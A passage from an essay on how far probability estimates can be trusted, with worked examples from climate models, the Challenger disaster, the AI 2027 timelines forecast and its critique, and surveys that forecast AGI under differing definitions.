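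This answers people who think such numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the numbers are reliable. Alexander's best evidence is the forecasting team Samotsvety. If the team says that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, replacing the 17% with another number would make its forecasts less accurate on average, and an oil trader who used the team's number would do better than one who guessed. But people know this only because Samotsvety has answered many similar questions whose outcomes are now known. Nobody has comparable evidence that 20% is a better estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe than 2%.

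The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Alexander agrees that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than probabilities about politics, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing probabilities about AI. They disagree mainly about how people will interpret the published numbers. Alexander trusts listeners to ask what a number is based on, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect policymakers to read a percentage that expresses an expert's vague fear and become vaguely afraid themselves.

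### The critics since 2024

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" didn't mean unimportant. They rejected the view of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species, the comparison that had so alarmed the concerned group in the 2023 study.

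By November 2026, they were putting more stress on how much AI could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology progresses. They want a wide range of defences against its risks, and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected. This is close to the 2024 advice to prefer policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk, and it doesn't require agreement on a probability of extinction.

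They also want to measure some of what people had been arguing about in the abstract. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will take over AI research, so the three have founded an organisation, STABL, to study this and other questions. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended problems, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. In the 2023 study, the skeptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, but that theoretical arguments did little to.

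## Numbers that come out of models

People who distrust expert hunches often prefer a model, a simplified description of some part of the world from which anyone can calculate the same answer. Its assumptions are easier to examine than a hunch. But the calculation only gives the probability of an outcome if the model is right. To turn it into a forecast about the world, someone has to judge that the model is good enough for the purpose, and the model can't supply that judgment. (Even the two-thirds that Sherlock Holmes deduced, in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, holds only if the jewel really is in one of the six busts.)

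Weather forecasters can check every day how far to trust their models, but climate scientists who project temperatures for 2100 cannot. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range that covered the middle 90% of its models' projections of global temperature, but called the true value only "likely" to fall inside it, which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. The scientists lowered the figure because all the models might share the same errors, and they had no equation for how far to lower it.

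### When the argument itself may be wrong

The problem is worst for very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that readers want is

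P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

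The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest term to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand and changes only the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
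| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The formula therefore shows that readers shouldn't simply accept the one-in-a-billion estimate, but it doesn't give them a reliable replacement. It matters much less for larger risks. If an argument puts a risk at 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes the estimate.

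The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give a drug. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built from the theory, or in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations 99% each, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

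*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the overall chance is 10^-15. That is still tiny, but it is ten trillion trillion times larger than Mangano's figure.

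A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists had a second argument of this kind for the collider's safety. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, and these bodies are still there.

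### Multiplying guesses

Many estimates of unusual risks break an event into steps and multiply the chances. Six steps give 1.6% if each has a 50% chance, 12% at 70%, and 53% at 90%. Someone who cannot say whether a typical step has a 50% or a 90% chance therefore knows very little about the product, even though the multiplication is exact.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% for the five steps after that. The product is about 5%. Raising each of the first five figures by 10 percentage points would make it 12%, and lowering each by 10 points would make it 1.8%. Carlsmith offered the figures as rough judgments,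 and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The steps do show where people disagree, which 5% alone would hide. But each step's probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and people easily forget this, as Silver did with Trump's nomination.

A chain can also give too low an estimate because it describes only one route to the outcome. If a disaster could happen in five unrelated ways, each with a 12% chance, the chance of at least one is 47%. The choice of which outcome to break into steps can also raise or lower the estimate. At 50% per step, listing six things that must all go wrong for AI to cause a disaster gives a 1.6% chance of disaster, while listing six things that must all go right to avoid one gives 98.4%.

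### Pricing a tonne of carbon dioxide

Governments have based regulations on chains of this kind. Economists use integrated assessment models to calculate how much emissions will warm the planet and how much that warming will cost. The main result is the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for policy analysis.

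One of his complaints was about the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. Damage of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $370 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, but $7.6 billion at 5%. The right rate depends partly on how much weight people give to later generations, so climate data can't determine it.

Pindyck also objected that economists had essentially made up the equation that links warming to economic losses. They have some evidence about mild warming but none about an economy that is 6°C warmer. In 2012, the economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this matters by adding a term to the equation in DICE, a leading model by William Nordhaus. At 2.5°C of warming, the original equation gives a loss of 1.5% of world output and Weitzman's gives 1.7%. At 6°C, they give 8% and 50%. The world has warmed by little more than 1°C, so existing data can't show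 which equation is more accurate at 6°C. Yet Pindyck thought the possibility of a catastrophe was the main reason to care about the social cost of carbon.

The modellers accepted many of these criticisms but not the conclusion. John Weyant argued in 2017 that people can learn from the models how policies compare without trusting any exact figure. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock pointed out the same year that officials who weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation need some value for emissions, because leaving it out in effect sets it at zero.

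Pindyck did not want to use zero either. He proposed asking experts how likely climate change was to cause very large economic losses, and what it would take to prevent them. In a 2019 paper, he reported that this gave a social cost of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 if he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts. No elaborate equations make these figures look more scientific than they are. But the choice of which experts to keep cut the answer by at least half, so Pindyck's method still relies on guesswork, although the guesswork is easier to see.

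### A small error in the equations

Even a model that is almost exactly right can produce badly wrong probabilities. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith gave a simple example in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). A scientist models the fish in a pond, where x is the population as a share of the largest possible one:

next generation = 4x(1 − x)

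The real fish population follows a slightly different equation from the model's. From the same starting point, the two equations give results that differ by at most 0.005 after one generation. Suppose both start at exactly 0.3.

| Generation | Model | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

After ten generations, the model predicts a nearly empty pond, while the real one is a third full. The error here comes from the model itself, whereas in the better-known butterfly effect, a small error in the starting point grows. A forecaster can allow for the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting points and counting how often each result occurs. Doing so here would give a neat set of probabilities around the wrong answer. Frigg and his co-authors showed that someone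 who bets on such probabilities can quickly go broke.

Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth made a related case against the official UK climate projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for local conditions decades ahead in squares 25 km wide. They accepted that people are warming the planet but doubted that models with known errors could support such local detail. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that a pond chosen for its erratic behaviour doesn't show that climate models are equally fragile. The objection is fair, because a long-run average can be predictable even when the path is not. The pond example proves that small structural errors can ruin a forecast, but somebody still has to find out whether they do in a particular case.

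In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), the statistician Erica Thompson calls the place where all of a model's assumptions are true "model land". She describes two ways out. Forecasters can repeatedly compare the model with reality, as weather services do. If they can't, they have to rely on expert judgment about how the model might mislead them, and say so.

### What the model leaves out

Some outcomes are missing from a model. Fauriat (2026) stresses in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that such an outcome does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". Testing the model with different inputs doesn't reveal the omission, since every test uses the same list of variables.

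One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The coldest earlier launch had been at about 12°C, but the morning of the accident was around freezing.

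The official figure did not reflect the danger, but engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold the night before the launch. The discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. It left out the flights without O-ring damage, which had all taken place in warmer weather. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used all the flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at the launch temperature. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and that decision-makers often have only rough, contested judgments like theirs.

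Mortgage investors made a similar mistake before 2008. Suppose a security loses money only if large numbers of borrowers default in four regions at once, and the chance of such widespread defaults is 3% in each region. If the regions are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.03^4, or about 1 in 1.2 million. Now suppose that one of those three percentage points comes from a nationwide fall in house prices. The chance of a loss is then at least 1%, more than 12,000 times as high, even though the chance in each region is still 3%.

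The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its safest class of one complex mortgage security a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% defaulted, according to Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In August 2007, the finance chief of the bank Goldman Sachs said it had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price changes are normally distributed, even one such day has a probability below 10^-130. The reasoning of Ord and colleagues implies that these moves showed the bank's model was wrong.

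### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a quantitative model whose code readers could inspect. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Definitions of such milestones are disputed. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

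Their first method extended a trend that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found in the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Measured in human working time, that length was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks of about a month and a half, and Lifland thought 10 years. Both gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which the length keeps doubling every 4.5 months, and another 40% to one that starts at that rate but on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

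The physicist and blogger titotal took the model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the accelerating curve. The time needed for n doublings on it is

4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)² + … = 45(1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length in under four years from any starting length. When one reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

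The table shows when each curve reaches the two thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve it adds only eight months. The curve's shape matters more than most things people might argue about, and titotal found little justification for making it accelerate. One argument offered for acceleration, about companies releasing their models sooner after training, actually counted against it.

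The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so even the "constant" curve accelerated in the final results. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the result implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which started from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, then added time for the remaining gaps between doing well on the test and doing the job. titotal discovered that the code didn't use the fitted curve. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which were quite different from the curve's, so a reader could easily have mistaken their judgment for a calculation.

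To show how little the data narrowed the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each a defensible fit to past results. The predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

### Replies and revisions

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical results. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that no data exist on some of the most important factors, and that leaving those factors out would be worse than estimating them. They regarded their forecast as the best available and invited others to improve on it.

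Some readers took a middle position. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the substance of titotal's work but argued that it demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier decision to distrust the accelerating curve and set its probability to about zero, which was possible only because the code was public. But being the best available forecast is a weak defence if the forecast is poor. The American economist Paul Samuelson's textbook projected for years that Soviet output would overtake American output, and readers would have done better with no projection.

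Later results favour each side on different points. On RE-Bench, a curve fitted to the scores alone levelled off at around 0.5. The forecasters refused to use it because they knew that scores of 1 were possible, and by the end of 2025 AI had scored 1.13. Their judgment beat the fit. (titotal hadn't believed the fit either.)

Task length grew from 15 minutes to three hours in the roughly 14 months to April 2026. The accelerating curve gives 14 months for that increase, constant doubling every 4.5 months gives 16, and METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months gives 25. The long-run rate was clearly too slow, but a two-month difference is too small to show which of the other two is better, and they diverge enormously later. With Jurkovic's middle estimates and the research speed-up included, the accelerating curve would have passed a month and a half of work by mid-2026, which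 was much too fast.

Meanwhile, the forecast kept changing. Lifland's first revision put the median at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, with a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because its makers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. The revisions were sensible, but a shift of several years that comes mainly from rebuilding the model indicates how uncertain any single version was.

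Some readers took the scenario's date to be firmer than it was meant to be. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team considered that year one of the most likely, and that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true.

### What does a six-week delay achieve?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company's other research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to those capabilities does too.

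Two to three days sounds very exact for a model whose predecessor had been off by years, though a model can be poor at predicting dates and still good at estimating the difference between them. If it puts everything two years too early, with and without the delay, the error cancels. That works only if the errors affect both cases equally. A delay could change what rival companies do, for example, and a model that leaves out their response would miss its effect. Lifland adds that the group thinks the figure is slightly too low, a judgment that doesn't come from the model itself.

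Lifland's estimates are medians from wide distributions. Comparing several policies requires less accuracy from a model than predicting when any one effect will occur. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model for AI research, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
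|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, throughout | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the model, a repeated wait has a far larger effect than one late training run. That ranking is easy to explain and would probably stay the same under moderate changes to the model, but the exact number of days might change.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure for superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model. Because both estimates share that model's assumptions, their agreement is a check on the calculation but not on the assumptions.

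### A break in a steady trend

A forecaster who distrusts complicated models might instead extend a long, steady trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training.

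*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend from February would have given a fall of about 0.017 by November, but at the new rate the fall was about 0.117. Nothing in more than three years of steady data indicated that the rate would change, and an error band calculated from the old trend would have been narrow because the data had been so steady.

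The new line is also a model, and a less secure one, since it rests on only the few AI models released since February. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the steep decline could continue or become steeper. Both explanations fit the existing points, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

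It is also unclear how much we can infer from the break about what AI can do. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader indices of AI capability show no such break. METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

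## Outcomes that have no agreed measure

Many of the outcomes people care about most have no agreed measure. People disagree about how to tell whether democracy has weakened, AI has transformed work or life has got better, and some conclude that such things are "not reducible to numbers". By contrast, OpenAI can calculate pretraining loss to several decimal places, even if nobody is sure what a fall in it means for the rest of the world.

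Saying that an outcome has no agreed measure can mean three different things. The outcome may be so vague that no rule settles whether it happened. It may be real but visible only through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for it. Or it may combine several values that have no common scale. Tetlock and his colleagues test their questions by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the whole future, and this test helps to tell the three meanings apart.

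### Vague outcomes

Suppose someone forecasts a 60% chance that AI will transform work by 2040. Even a clairvoyant who could see every office and factory in 2040 couldn't say whether the forecast came true, because it doesn't specify how much has to change. The table lists three possible meanings of "transform work" and the probability that a single hypothetical forecaster might give each.

| Meaning | Chance by 2040 |
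|---|---|
| Most employees use AI every day | 95% |
| A fifth of today's occupations employ almost nobody | 30% |
| Fewer than half of adults under 65 have a job | 5% |

If the 60% is an average of these figures, weighted by how likely each meaning is, it depends partly on what the forecaster thinks other people mean by "transform", and evidence about the labour market will not improve that part of the estimate. Two people who agree about everything that will happen could still say 95% and 5% because they define the word differently.

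A speaker can usually fix vagueness by choosing a definition, though that definition may not answer the original question. Any exact cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, but a forecaster can give probabilities for several levels of employment instead of just one.

### Hidden outcomes

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. On a definition like this, "democracy weakens" could mean that the government has become less likely to leave office if the voters reject it. The clairvoyant could tell whether this had happened, but it is hard for anyone else to judge because nobody can observe how a government responds to defeat until it loses an election.

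Democracy has no agreed measure, so researchers use proxies. The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to rate countries on matters such as press freedom and fair elections. Other researchers count things that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that although the expert ratings showed a worldwide decline over the previous decade, the more objective indicators showed little sign of one. The experts may have become more pessimistic, or rulers may have learned to undermine democracy in subtler ways that the objective indicators don't capture.

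A forecaster who is 90% sure that the average expert rating of democracy will fall could be right about the rating even if democracy itself does not decline. Whether democracy declines is a question of fact, so better evidence would help. For example, researchers could check the ratings against court records or leaked documents.

### Values with no common scale

"Life gets better" is vague and hard to observe, and it also has no agreed measure, which neither a definition nor more evidence would fix. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about several parts of a good life. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The median forecasts for combined deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS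 and malaria in 2050 were 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress.

Yet the panel expected life satisfaction to hardly rise. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

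If all of this comes true, people may still disagree about whether life got better overall, even though the clairvoyant can report every figure exactly. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the difficulty in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a long life with few friends seems neither better nor worse than a shorter life with many. If the two were equal in value, adding one month to the long life would make it better. Most people would say it still isn't better, so the two lives were not equal either. Raz called such options incommensurable.

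In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that things without a common unit can still be comparable. No unit measures both health and friendship, but 20 more healthy years would plainly outweigh the loss of one acquaintance. In a 2002 paper she argued that two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

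A forecaster can sensibly put a probability on "life gets better" if almost everything improves, or if the gains are much larger than the losses. In a mixed case, someone first has to make a value judgment about how much each part counts.

Economists often use money as the common scale. The LEAP panel expected that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. But some panellists pointed out that a minority of heavy users dominates this average, and a payment that means little to a rich person may mean a great deal to a poor one. Adding up the gains in dollars means accepting that heavy users and richer people count for more.

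### From the proxy to the outcome

A sceptic about forecasts of such outcomes could argue as follows:

1. The outcome is what matters.
2. People can forecast only a proxy for it.
3. The link between the proxy and the outcome is itself uncertain.
4. So confidence about the proxy does not carry over to the outcome.

Some decisions depend on something more specific than a broad outcome such as "transformation." A city planning retraining courses needs to know how many residents will lose their jobs, whether or not anyone would call the change a transformation.

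People can forecast an outcome itself, not only a proxy for it, even when nobody can check the result. A detective, for example, can be 80% sure who committed a murder that nobody will ever solve. But nobody can score that forecast, so a sceptic can still argue that only forecasts of the proxy can build up a track record.

The link between a proxy and the outcome it stands for is more uncertain in some cases than in others. Some proxies set a minimum for the probability of the outcome. A country that tests a nuclear bomb has nuclear weapons, so the probability that it has them is at least as high as the probability of a test. Other proxies become less reliable as people use them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. AI companies have strong reasons to do well on benchmarks, and Sarma, Bhatt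 and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions have leaked into training data.

The sceptic's conclusion is mostly right. The outcome's overall chance is the average of its chances with and without the proxy, weighted by how likely each case is, as in Ord and colleagues' calculation for flawed arguments. Suppose forecasters give the proxy a 96% chance, and the outcome has a 5% chance if the proxy doesn't happen.

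| Chance of the outcome if the proxy happens | Overall chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 87% |

Someone who can't choose between these rows knows little about the outcome, however good the 96% is. (Whether they should then give a range instead of a single probability is a separate dispute.) If the outcome is vague, the figures in the left-hand column have no definite meaning until somebody defines it, and better evidence alone won't fix that.

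### The years 2047 and 2116

A forecast about AI can shift by decades depending on how the outcome is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that described machines overtaking people in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when they could do so for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

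The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation of jobs should therefore be at least as likely by any given year as machines that can do every task. The forecasts are averages over many people, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but anyone who bet at both averages would break de Finetti's rule of coherence.

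Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. It exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having such a job in mind may have led them to give later dates.

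Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the later date should not include the time employers need to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless explain it that way in their summary, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that report's text, which human researchers then checked. If specialists can misread the definition with the survey in front of them, many respondents may have misread it too.

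Even with the definition fixed, the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Some respondents gave years for set probabilities, while others gave probabilities for set years.

| Question | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply the year | 17 |
| Every task, respondents supply the probability | 34 |
| Every task, both groups combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both groups combined | 93 |
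| Human level in the respondent's own field, from past progress | 19 |

The last row is the median result of extrapolating from each researcher's estimate of progress so far. It is close to the forecast for tasks, which is some reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116, although these estimates of progress are imprecise.

### Deciding that AGI exists

Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) also vary. Sarma and colleagues call it a family of related concepts, but mainly use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In LEAP's 2026 definition, a commercial system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that can't lay bricks, or that costs four times as much as an accountant,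 could still meet this definition, but neither would qualify as "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

The easier standard did not get the earlier date, although one would expect it to. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the median date at 2050 if that happens. The experts gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 on the same condition. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is later than 2050. The two surveys had different respondents and combined their answers differently, and a panel might agree some years after the technology arrives. Any of these factors could hide a real difference of opinion or create the appearance of one.

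Some forecasters don't define the outcome they predict. The State of AI Report for 2026 ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report has strict rules for grading its own predictions, including that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. Those rules can't be used to grade a prediction that states no conditions.

The Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) defines parity by an exam. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reprints the rules. Three experts put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science for two hours. The experts choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. The machine has to outscore at least two of the students. About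 2,800 people have made forecasts, and the site has shown a 96% chance that a machine will pass before 2040. A reader who sees only the title would think that machines are almost certain to match human intelligence by then.

That is a demanding exam, and 96% may well be a good forecast of the result. But passing a two-hour exam doesn't show whether a machine could run a school or care for a patient for a year. The question also resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody holds such an exam, so the 96% is the chance that a machine would pass if someone held one.

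The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need for an exam. This question is easy to settle if Bostrom makes a clear statement, but it is about one philosopher's opinion. Participants later answered two other questions about very advanced AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
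|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2070, cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% | 25% |
| By 2070, world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year | 3.8% | 16% |

Groups of different sizes answered the three questions, and only the Bostrom question was part of the tournament, which offered rewards. Still, the other two outcomes got lower probabilities despite having 20 more years to happen. A newspaper could accurately report that superforecasters gave advanced AI a one-in-five or a one-in-26 chance, depending on which row it chose.

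Agreeing on a definition would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions about AI.

### Measuring a little

The American consultant Douglas Hubbard thinks people give up on measurement too easily. In *How to Measure Anything* (2007), he defines a measurement as an observation, expressed as a quantity, that reduces uncertainty but need not remove it. He argues that if something matters, it must have effects that someone could detect. If people can detect it, he says, they can detect more or less of it, so they can measure it.

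Hubbard's favourite illustrations use very little data. Suppose a union wants to know how many hours a week AI saves its members. It picks five at random and asks them. The chance that all five save more time than the median member is 1 in 32, and so is the chance that all five save less. So there is a 93.75% chance that the median lies between the lowest and highest answers. If these are one hour and six hours, the union has learned a good deal by asking five members.

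This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can learn anything about a hidden outcome. For vague outcomes, Hubbard also suggests asking what decision the measurement is for. The union may find that it wanted to know about hours saved all along. The method works less well when people with different aims use the same word. An employer and a union could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether work had changed for the better, because they weight the figures differently.

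Forecasters can also ask many small questions instead of one large one. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss whether a new Korean war was brewing in 2013. Nobody could score an answer to that question, unlike forecasts of whether North Korea would test a nuclear device or fire artillery at the South. The more of these events happen, the more worried one should be. LEAP works in a similar way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts vague claims about AGI with LEAP's question about when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips. The AI Digest survey also used a small set of questions, which covered benchmark scores, revenue and public concern.

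A cluster of questions provides more evidence about an outcome when the questions are separate pieces of evidence. If someone gives an outcome a 10% chance, and each of five events is twice as likely if the outcome is coming, then seeing all five multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the chance to 78%, provided the events are otherwise independent. If all five are signs of the same thing, such as better performance on written tests, the odds only double and the chance rises to 18%. The "twice as likely" is also somebody's judgment. The link between proxy and outcome therefore remains uncertain, but a cluster replaces one large judgment with several smaller ones that people can discuss separately.

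### Which small questions are worth asking?

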